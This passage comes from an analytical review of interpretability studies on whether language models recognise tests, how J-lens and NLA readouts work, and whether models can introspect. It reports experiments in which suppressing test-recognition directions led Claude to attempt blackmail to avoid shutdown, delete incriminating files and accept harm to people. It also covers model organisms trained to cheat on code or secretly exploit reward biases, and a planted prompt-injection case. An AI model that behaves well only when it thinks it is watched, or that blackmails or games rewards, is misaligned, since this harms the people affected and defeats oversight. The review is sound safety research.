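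As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced Claude's spoken recognition that the situation was fake by less and produced no misaligned actions, so pushing Claude hard in just any direction isn't enough to produce the full effect. But the control has gaps. Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without garbling the output. The random features also matched the strength of only the ten SAE features, not the four directions from prompt pairs, which had their own lengths.

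Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" caused several kinds of bad behaviour, and much more of it than suppressing random features did. In one conversation, Claude trained a model on user data marked "do not use" while saying that this broke the rules. In another, it managed a mine, learned that toxic runoff had poisoned people downstream, and called the harm a manageable trade-off.

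These examples don't fit well with the idea that suppression just made Claude think the situation was real. A model that believes real people are drinking the water has more reason to stop. It might carry on anyway if it behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched. But Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, though it calls this search far from airtight. Also, in most of the new misbehaviour, Claude went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test mainly reminds the model of its ethical principles. The feature might instead carry a general suspicion that is useful in real situations too, and Claude might become gullible without it.

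Suppressing a feature shows how it can affect behaviour, but its effect in an ordinary run may differ. To study ordinary runs, Anthropic used the early version of Claude, which misbehaved more often and said less about tests. Anthropic ran each honeypot ten times and checked whether the activity of the four features predicted the outcome. Among the runs that didn't mention a test, the features' activity only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. It was an even weaker predictor when Anthropic measured it on the prompt alone. Most of the variation in Claude's behaviour must have had other causes.

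### The blackmail experiment

Ten months later, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported a similar experiment on the same model, using the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the blackmail scenario. They read the words that appeared in the top 20 of the readout at any layer and token, and picked out 28 that they considered unambiguous signs that Claude had recognised the scenario as artificial, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and fragments such as "hypoth". They removed the directions for these words from the middle layers at every token, and ran each prompt 30 times with and without this ablation.

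Without the ablation, Claude identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. With the ablation, it identified the test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In the unaltered runs, Claude typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". In the altered runs, it treated the shutdown as a real threat to its existence, and in a few it concluded that blackmail was its only option.

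If all the runs were independent, the 95% intervals for the rate of attempted blackmail would be about 0% to 2% without the ablation and 4% to 12% with it. But each prompt was run 30 times, and runs of the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would make 180 runs about as informative as 46 independent ones, since 180 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 46. The intervals would widen to roughly 0% to 8% and 3% to 18%, and overlap. The increase is still probably real, partly because Anthropic had found one of similar size with different scenarios and a different way of choosing directions, but its exact size is much less certain.

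Claude didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 altered runs. In the large majority of these, it declined on ethical grounds, with reasoning such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test is one cause of Claude's good behaviour here, but not the only one.

### What did the ablation remove?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the 28 words as signs of evaluation awareness. On the most natural reading, Claude believed it was in a test, the ablation removed this belief, and Claude then responded to the emails as if they were real. This would explain the change in Claude's reasoning and its attempts at blackmail.

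But only four of the 28 entries ("benchmark", "bench", "evalu" and "testing") are about testing, and another four are forms of "experiment". The other 20 are about things that are false, artificial, hypothetical or simulated. Removing them may have deprived Claude of the general idea that something can be made up, in which case it would take the emails at face value whether or not it had previously judged them to be a test.

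The ablation may also have made it harder for Claude to write the words themselves, because J-lens directions are, by construction, those that make a model more likely to say particular words. Some of the fall from 71% to 3% could therefore reflect Claude no longer saying that the scenario was staged, while still treating it as staged. Losing the remark might be enough to change its behaviour, since a model that has written "this is a test" can reread the sentence while deciding what to do. In the 2025 system card, Anthropic notes that either the internal recognition or the spoken remark could be holding misbehaviour back.

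One honeypot test suggests that Claude's remarks about being tested don't fully explain its behavior. In its unaltered response, Claude refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", Claude deleted them. This is a single example, and Anthropic notes that the intervention may have worsened Claude's reasoning, since Claude deleted the files without any discussion.

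Damage of that kind is a third explanation for the blackmail results. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing larger parts of the J-space can make a model worse at reasoning without making its text incoherent. A model that reasons less carefully may be more likely to settle on blackmail. The altered runs do contain sensible ethical arguments, so any damage was limited. But the paper reports no comparison in which the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for 28 unrelated words in the same scenario. Anthropic's random features are a partial control for steering with SAE features, but they don't measure how much harm ablating 28 J-lens directions does.

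Neither study included a control that separates fiction from testing. The 2025 prompt pairs come closest, because some contrast a fictional scenario with a real one and others contrast testing with conversation. But Anthropic warns that each vector may represent several things at once, perhaps including ethical behaviour itself. It considers ethical behaviour less likely to be included because the prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

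The two studies are good evidence that Claude uses directions related to artificiality when it decides what to do in some staged scenarios. This supports the third of the five claims about "fake" from the start of this report, at least for these scenarios. The evidence that Claude believed "I am in a test" comes mostly from its written reasoning, where it said so in 71% of the unaltered runs. The word "privately" in Anthropic's post overstates how much the readout in this experiment added to what testers could already see.

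### The planted search results

The case of the planted search results has no such written statement. Gurnee and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified the fabricated news about Anthropic as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's behaviour) and therefore left the news out of its reply.

The timing fits, because "fake" and "injection" appeared in the readout before Claude wrote that reply. But the researchers didn't remove these words to see whether Claude would then mention the results. Without that test, we can't rule out that Claude ignored the news for another reason, such as that it reflected badly on Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on "omitting concerning information about Anthropic", under deception by omission. A model could also regard a report as fake because it is unwelcome, as people often do.

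Recognising an attack also doesn't explain why Claude reported made-up research progress instead of telling the user that the search results looked suspicious or that it had found nothing reliable. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the readout at the question mark contained "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure". The researchers interpret this as a turn towards candour, but a question that accuses somebody of hiding something would evoke those words anyway.

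### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked more systematically for cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so, using their NLA, which describes activations in sentences. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail without mentioning a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is a complete statement, unlike the word "fake", though NLA descriptions also contain many false statements.

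To count such cases, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the descriptions for those tokens. If any description indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation, they counted the response as aware. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output.

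The researchers treat 5% as roughly the noise level, because the NLA flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. Since one hit among 50 tokens is enough to flag a response, small differences in the hit rate per token become large differences in the share of responses flagged. If tokens were independent, a hit rate of 0.08% per token would flag 4% of responses, and 0.45% would flag 20%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that a 20% rate doesn't mean Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The method can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail scenario, it gave a lower rate than counting Claude's own written statements did, partly because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written statement about testing didn't mention testing.

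Nobody can observe directly what Claude believes, so the researchers changed the conditions in three ways and checked whether the measure moved as expected.

First, they compared evaluations with real use, where the measure was low. Second, they steered Claude towards or away from a direction for being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. This shows that the NLA can detect the direction, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude believes. The researchers made the direction from a prompt saying that the model was being tested, so we should expect an NLA to describe the result in terms of testing.

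Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a formal multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. This is the most informative of the three checks because it changes what Claude reads without directly editing its activations.

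Gurnee and colleagues repeated the checks with their J-lens score, which compares "fictional" and "simulation" with a hundred unrelated words. Steering moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations. Rewriting the prompts lowered it on all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The highest-scoring evaluations, among them the blackmail scenario and a test of flattery, scored two to three units above real use. The score is a difference in log-probabilities, so the two words were about 7 to 20 times as prominent in these evaluations as in real use, relative to the unrelated words. But only 12 of the 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, and only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations. The score therefore separates some tests from real use very well but not others, and Claude may not recognise those others as tests at all.

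Because the two methods agree, the NLA's descriptions of testing are unlikely to be mere inventions. The agreement doesn't show that the recognition affects Claude's answers on these evaluations, because the researchers didn't measure whether the answers got better or worse when they suppressed it. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did change Claude's behaviour by editing an NLA description. The user had asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Nobody has reported the equivalent edit for "this is a safety evaluation".

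### Recognising a test or recognising its format

The rewritten chemistry question is more realistic than the original, but it also no longer looks like an exam question. This limits its value as evidence, because a measure that tracked the layout of exam questions would also fall, even if the model did not represent what exams are for.

Most studies of open models share this problem. Researchers typically train a linear probe to separate testing from real use and take a high score as evidence of evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 such probes on an 80-layer model and compared them with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons rule out the crudest shortcuts, but the probes could still be responding to the format of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably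 in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same approach to models of different sizes and found that probe scores rise with size.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose. She had a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and tested probes on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. One probe was trained on ordinary benchmark questions and real requests, as in earlier work, and the other on all four groups of prompts in the table. The table shows the percentage of each group that each probe classified as tests.

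| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned what a benchmark looks like. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting structure rather than style.

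Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that the model also encodes a prompt's purpose, as distinct from its format. This is less convincing than the first result. The opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a test, so a probe that gets 100% of such lines right has probably learned that particular dataset's style. Devbunova acknowledges that these lines are only a stand-in for conversational tests.

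Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether various prompts were tests, and had another model sort the reasons they gave. In the models under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the models of about 12 billion or more, this fell to about 60%, while about 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out why somebody would ask the question. A measure of how much each input token affected the answer also supports this. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect in the smaller Phi-3 model and about 45% in the larger one.

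Singh and Chaudhary asked their models directly about testing. The models might never have considered it otherwise, and their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Singh and Chaudhary also tried to change the models' answers from "test" to "real use". Rewriting the prompt worked in 48% of cases, steering in 27%, and the two together in about 71%. Rewriting worked better than steering on average, which suggests that much of the relevant information was in the text rather than in any single direction. Steering came closer to matching rewriting in the larger models.

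Even a good probe may predict little about what a model will do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Given a random prompt from an honesty test and another from a real conversation, a probe at each model's best layer could tell which was which more than 70% of the time. But the probe's score on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than random directions could achieve.

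At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test recognition, so there was also very little to predict. For one model, only about 5 of 3,000 responses contained any. But steering models along the probe's direction raised their spoken recognition by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, in that suppressing a feature had clear effects but the feature's natural variation predicted little. So a direction that can trigger talk of testing may not be what usually triggers it.

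Heidari and colleagues also compared training stages of the open Olmo 3 models. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, already separated tests from conversations to some extent. The separation improved when the models learned to imitate example responses, then stayed about the same. Exam questions and chat continue differently, so telling them apart helps a base model predict text, and the original distinction may have been about genres of text. Post-training could have given it a new use, but the probe results don't show whether it did.

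These findings from small models don't apply straightforwardly to Claude. Emails about an affair don't look like a multiple-choice benchmark, and Devbunova's probes classed none of the prompts from two collections of harmful requests as tests. So sensitivity to exam layout can't explain the "fake" reading in the blackmail scenario. A different surface cue might, such as the convenient way the emails supply both a threat and the means to fight it. But a careful person would use the same cue to conclude that the emails were staged. A model can likewise rely on cues and still recognise a test, provided it draws a conclusion about its situation from them rather than only reacting to them.

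### Newer models

Models have become more likely to say that they are being tested since these experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports that the model does this significantly more often than its predecessors. Its internal representations also "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", but Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. Tests and real use differ in many ways that a representation could pick up, so this ability could reflect anything from a firm belief to a sensitivity to format. Heidari and colleagues mention that one outside evaluator declined to formally assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

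Counting how often a model mentions testing can also mislead, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it. A model that always raised the question and usually dismissed it could score as high as one that was convinced it was being tested. The rate also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If a model raised the possibility in 90% of tests and 45% of real tasks, seeing it do so would only double the odds that it was in a test.

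## Is the thought the model's own, and can the model report it?

The testers who wrote the blackmail scenario know that its emails are invented, but the executive in the emails believes everything in them is real. A model has to keep track of both views to continue the text well. It learned to predict text by people who disagree with one another and who write about mistaken characters, so it must represent many beliefs held by others. "Fake" in a readout could stand for what the author knows or what a suspicious reader would say, and Claude has noticed that the emails are invented only if the judgment is its own.

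Claude in this sense is the Assistant, the character that post-training adds to a base model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts through a post-trained model and its base model and compared the J-lens readouts. A word that appears only in the post-trained model's readout probably reflects the Assistant's view of the text, not that of someone in the text.

| Prompt | Post-trained model | Base model |
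|---|---|---|
| The user took 8,000 mg of Tylenol | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| The model plays another character | "disclaimer" and "fictional" often rank highly | Neither ever ranks highly |
| Researchers force a choice against the model's preference | "BUT" is strong | "BUT" is much weaker |
| The user tells the model not to think of something | Words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials, "damn" in 82% | 17% and 30% |

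### Reactions to what the user writes

In the Tylenol prompt, a user mentions the dose in passing and writes that all their pain is gone. The researchers took the readout at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. When they lowered the dose to a standard 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's readout changed to "safely", "safe" and "maximum", while the base model's stayed the same. The user doesn't think the dose is dangerous, so "dangerous" can't be the model's representation of what the user thinks.

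Nine prompts about bereavement gave a similar result. In each, the user mentioned a recent loss while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" were at the top of both models' readouts while they were answering. But while the models were still processing the message, these words were more prominent in the post-trained model's readout.

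The likely explanation is that a base model tracks the user's situation because it has to predict what the user will write next. A post-trained model no longer has to do this, so it can use the same activations to prepare the Assistant's answer. If so, "dangerous" is part of preparing that answer, but it isn't necessarily the Assistant's assessment, because Claude may only be getting ready to write a warning.

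### Words about the model's own conduct

Some readouts concern what the model itself is doing. For the role-play result, Gurnee and colleagues also used 12 long conversations in which the Assistant's behaviour gradually drifts away from Claude's. "Disclaimer" never occurs in the transcripts and "fiction" only rarely, so the readout isn't copied from the text. The researchers think the model is marking its next reply as something it wouldn't say by default. If so, "fictional" is Claude's own judgment about its part in the conversation.

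The "BUT" experiment has the best controls. The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When it clearly preferred one, they wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other. "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly right after the forced choice. It was much weaker when they forced Claude's preferred option, a false statement such as a wrong capital city, or a choice that clashed with somebody else's preferences, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing to raise food costs.

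An unexpected word can't explain this, because a wrong capital is unexpected too. A general sense that somebody is acting out of character can't explain it either, because the campaigner was also acting out of character. So "BUT" seems to track a conflict with Claude's own preferences, at least if what Claude usually chooses counts as a preference. Claude didn't voice the objection. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had been made to choose, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it retracted the choice, but only to say that it had no preferences.

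In the control with false statements, words like "false" and "despite" followed the statements in both the base model and the post-trained one, so a model evidently doesn't need the Assistant's point of view to register a factual mistake. "ERROR" over buggy code could likewise come from ordinary text prediction, in which case the assessment wouldn't belong to anyone in particular.

"Damn" is the most striking of these readouts, but its interpretation is the least certain. Both models copied the required sentence perfectly every time, so nothing in the text indicates a failure. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call the words a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents something about its own thinking. They consider this interpretation more speculative than their others because the instruction alone might produce the words.

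Dehaene and Naccache asked whether the J-space encodes error detection, and they cite "damn", which appeared "after failing to comply", as something similar. This assumes that "damn" is a reaction to the failure, which the researchers left open. A milder instruction could supply the successful trials that these prompts lacked, since models told to "ignore" a concept kept it out of the readout much more often.

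Even so, Dehaene and Naccache call the overall contrast with the base model one of the paper's most arresting results. They conclude that the base model already has a workspace but doesn't seem to monitor itself, and that post-training adds the Assistant's perspective.

### One direction for everybody's fear

Post-training doesn't seem to give the Assistant a separate set of directions. Gurnee and colleagues cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same direction encodes an emotion whether it is the user's, a third person's or the Assistant's. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that a model represents the Assistant with much the same machinery it uses for other human and fictional character types.

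These findings are compatible with the Tylenol result. People use one concept of fear for their own fear and for other people's, and a model could do the same while using it more often from one point of view. So we can't tell from the direction whose state it represents. If "afraid" is active, the model may be representing a frightened user, character or Assistant. Similarly, if "fake" is active, we may not be able to tell who considers something fake.

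The position of a word gives some evidence of whether a thought is the model's own. In the model trained to cheat on coding tasks, words about deception were strongest when the researchers began the answer with "I", and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity.

They found something similar in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, this model would add chocolate to recipes and hide the reason from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout at the start of its answers, among words like "ai", "assistant" and "bot", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. This is decent evidence that the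 model connects the goal with itself, although the words alone don't show whose bias it is.

For the blackmail emails, we can partly work out whose view the "fake" feature represents by elimination. The characters don't think their emails are fake, which leaves the author, an imagined reader and Claude. Claude often called the scenario a test in its written reasoning, which suggests that the view is Claude's. This is a natural inference, but it depends on whether a model's statements about itself are about its internal states at all.

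### Naming a silently chosen sport

Gurnee and colleagues first tested this by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout at the colon just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

They repeated the swap with fourteen categories, including countries and animals, and always chose a replacement outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the top five in 88% of trials. This isn't very surprising, since J-lens vectors are by construction directions that make a model say things. The result also doesn't show that Claude had chosen a sport before it had to name one, because "soccer" at the colon may just be Claude preparing its answer.

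In a second, more informative version of the experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a fuller vector for each concept. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder, and scaled the two parts to the same size.

The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it brought the replacement into the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. When the researchers swapped the rest but held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, the rate fell to zero. So most of what Claude encodes about rugby has no direct effect on whether it says it was thinking of rugby. Claude could likewise encode a good deal about a scenario being staged that it cannot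 report.

Claude can also report words that it isn't about to write. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, although they hadn't, and asked what it detected. They wrote the start of its answer, in which it claimed to have detected a thought, and the most likely next word was "elephant". That word had already appeared in the readout at a comma in the prompt.

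The researchers then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations over the user's message. Claude now named lightning when it had to say what the thought was, but not earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it reported the added word in most trials. The J-space part of a fuller concept vector worked nearly as well, while the rest of that vector produced few reports even at several times the strength.

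This shows that a word can stay in the J-space until a question makes it relevant. But the experiment mainly tests which word Claude names, because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves. Another reader of the same prompt might also have guessed "elephant" without access to Claude's activations, because it is a stock example of something people can't avoid thinking about.

### Injected thoughts

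Jack Lindsey, one of Gurnee's co-authors, devised the underlying method, concept injection, in 2025. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't distinguish a model that observes its own states from one that makes up a plausible story about them. In concept injection, researchers choose the state themselves, so they can check the model's answer. They record a vector for a concept such as "bread", add it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model notices an injected thought and what it is about. They can also run the same conversation without an injection to count false alarms.

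Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing about 20% of injections at the best layer and strength, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*. They did particularly well with abstract, emotionally charged concepts such as "shutdown" and "secrecy". Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) gives the false-alarm rate as 0 in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, but luck clearly doesn't explain the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates.

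Some models could also use their recall of earlier intentions to distinguish their own words from words researchers had inserted into their replies. This is close to a sense of which thoughts are one's own. But Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

Injecting "bread" may simply make the model more likely to write "bread", so that it gives the right answer without observing anything about itself. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* calls this causal bypassing, Morris and Plunkett's term for cases where an intervention produces an accurate report by a path that doesn't go through the state being reported. Morris and Plunkett consider Lindsey's method the best available protection against it. Making "bread" more likely doesn't obviously explain why a model would first say that it had detected something.

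### A year of follow-up

The test on Llama 3.1 405B produced no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion, despite covering many combinations of layer and strength. The post also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but could not identify what had been injected.

An even simpler explanation is that injections disturb the model's answers in general. Suppose a model is asked whether it detects a thought, and its score (logit) for "no" is 6 points higher than for "yes". It then says "yes" about 0.25% of the time. If an injection shrinks the gap to 3, the model says "yes" nearly 5% of the time, which looks like detection. But the injection would also make the model say "yes" more often to "Is Paris in Germany?". *Introspection or entropy?* checks for this by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection, and concludes that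 current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises the same possibility for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Detecting that something is wrong may not be introspection either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. It should be impossible to pass using only the input, and passing should require the model to represent its own representations, rather than just have them.

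Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but couldn't reliably distinguish it from odd changes to the text. They conclude that the models may just detect anomalies of any kind. A general signal that something is off would also be a more modest explanation for many "fake" and "ERROR" readouts.

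The most favourable result for open models comes from *Latent Introspection* (2026), which injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model nearly always denied that anything had happened, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream. These signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

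General noise can't easily explain that, because the model could also identify the injected concept to some extent. With nine possible concepts, a perfect report would carry 3.17 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected. Qwen's reports carried 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 with the informative one. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary of the work by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, adds that even with a plain question, an injection moves the model's scores very slightly towards "yes".

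In December, Shiller (2026) reviewed the evidence in *LLM Introspection* after repeating the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He is not a reflexive sceptic, since he co-wrote the largely favourable commentary about the J-space with Butlin. He examined how correct answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states, and how much could be explained without introspection.

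Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. The strongest candidates for introspection are models whose internals only their developers can test. He thinks researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different. That seems right, and it applies to "elephant" and "lightning" as much as to Lindsey's original experiment.

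Training can teach a model to report injected concepts without giving it much self-knowledge. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model until it detected every injection and correctly named 84% of the concepts. But training it only to detect injections did little to improve its ability to name the concepts, and neither kind of training helped it much in controlling a concept.

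Part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. Researchers disagree about even human introspection, which some link closely to consciousness and others regard as an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's description of its own "creative" writing process isn't introspection.

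Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort or less. They had models reason about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models could seem to introspect by a looser definition and still fail this one. A model that infers a high temperature from its own erratic text fails because an outsider could infer the same thing from that text.

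### What a report adds to a readout

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model took some emails to be staged. "Fake" then appears in the J-lens readout, which the tester considers four times as likely if the model took them to be staged as if it didn't. The chance rises to 50%. When asked, the model says it thought the emails were fake, and the tester considers this four times as likely too. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance rises to 80%. But if whatever put "fake" in the readout would have made the model say this whether or not it took the emails to be staged, the report adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%.

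The second case is probably closer to the truth. A J-lens readout estimates what a model is disposed to say, and a report is the model saying it. In the sport and lightning experiments, reports depended almost entirely on the J-space. These results make the J-space look like a store of reportable thoughts, but they also make a report a poor check on what the lens finds there.

A report such as "I thought the executive's emails were invented" can still supply what the readout lacks: what is fake and who thinks so. However, the model might have worked this out by rereading the emails, so it should be compared with a different model that sees the same transcript. The report is evidence that the first model has access to its own states only if that model gets something right that the second can't.

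A model's reports about its reasons deserve less trust than its reports about the content of its thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They note that people also often invent explanations for their own behaviour. A model that says "I declined because I suspected a test" might therefore be right that it suspected a test but wrong about why it declined.

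Asking about a state can also create it. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When Claude was asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked what part of speech came next, the readout showed "adjective" at three places in the same passage. If a tester asks Claude whether some emails are fake and it says yes, it may have considered this only because it was asked.

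A model's denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected. With the plain prompt, Qwen missed 99.7% of the injections, so a tester who thought an injection was 50% likely should barely have changed that estimate after a "no". With the informative prompt, a "no" would lower the estimate from 50% to about 38%, assuming false alarms were rare. With the best Claude models in Lindsey's experiment, it would fall to about 44%. These figures are for artificial injections, and nobody knows how they carry over to states that arise naturally.

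There are also reasons to expect false denials. Models often deny having any mental states, regardless of what their activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues cite Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that a model can store the same fact about a person in two formats, depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person. Direct questions retrieve only facts stored in the format used for the person under discussion. A model that truthfully reports what it can access might therefore deny something that is still present elsewhere in its activations.

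## Which experiments would tell a thought from a mere signal?

A model's report and its J-lens readout are too closely linked to be checked against each other, so researchers need cases where they know the right answer by other means. They can create one by deliberately training a model to have a known flaw (a "model organism") and testing whether a readout reveals it.

### Flaws that researchers put there

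*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on two models described earlier. One learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents and then from practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues made this model and also gave it safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chat but not in longer coding jobs. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten of the readout after each stage of training.

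These words were already prominent after the documents alone, and practice made them more prominent. Safety training then made them somewhat less so. For the credit-card validator, a comparison model's readout instead contained ordinary words such as "code", "request" and "prompt".

The early signal could mean that the documents gave the model an aim, or only that they taught it to associate coding with the vocabulary of cheating. No version showed the signal on non-coding prompts, but either explanation would account for this, since the model's misbehaviour is mostly confined to coding and the documents were also about coding. The increase with practice is harder to explain by vocabulary, because practice added no new documents. A useful control would be to train a model on documents with the same vocabulary but the opposite message, such as guides for catching programmers who cheat. If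 "secretly" were just as prominent in that model, its prominence would be poor evidence of an aim.

Marks and colleagues made the second model, which secretly tries to please biased grading programs. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when the prompt was a sum, but they appeared most often when one of the supposed biases applied to the prompt, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. Nanda was very impressed, because many researchers had taken a while to find this hidden aim. But he suspects that training a model organism makes it think about its narrow training subject all the time, which an ordinary model with a hidden aim might not do.

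Model organisms are good for testing whether a method can find something that training put in the model. They are less useful for deciding whether that something is a thought, because researchers know what they trained the model to do but not what it is thinking when it gets a prompt such as "What is 17 times 23?"

### Changing what a model would say

Researchers can also test the workspace theory through training. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues call this test counterfactual reflection training.

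Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect when they interrupted it partway through a task with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the training answers, they showed the model 20 of Anthropic's written principles, then removed them. They trained it only on the answers, not on its actions in the tasks.

When the model had to summarise work in which it had invented a bug, this training cut its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so those words account for about five-sixths of the improvement.

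The second test, which used hidden instructions to deceive users, supports the theory less than it seems to. Deletion raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained.

Even the bug result may only reflect that the deletion made an admission harder to write, whatever the model was thinking. Most of the improvement came from the model openly admitting that it had made up the bug, and the deleted directions included those for "honestly", "truth" and "transparent". Researchers could also train a copy of the model on reflections about something unrelated to honesty, such as efficient code, to see how much of the effect depends on the content of the reflections.

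### Three explanations of "fake"

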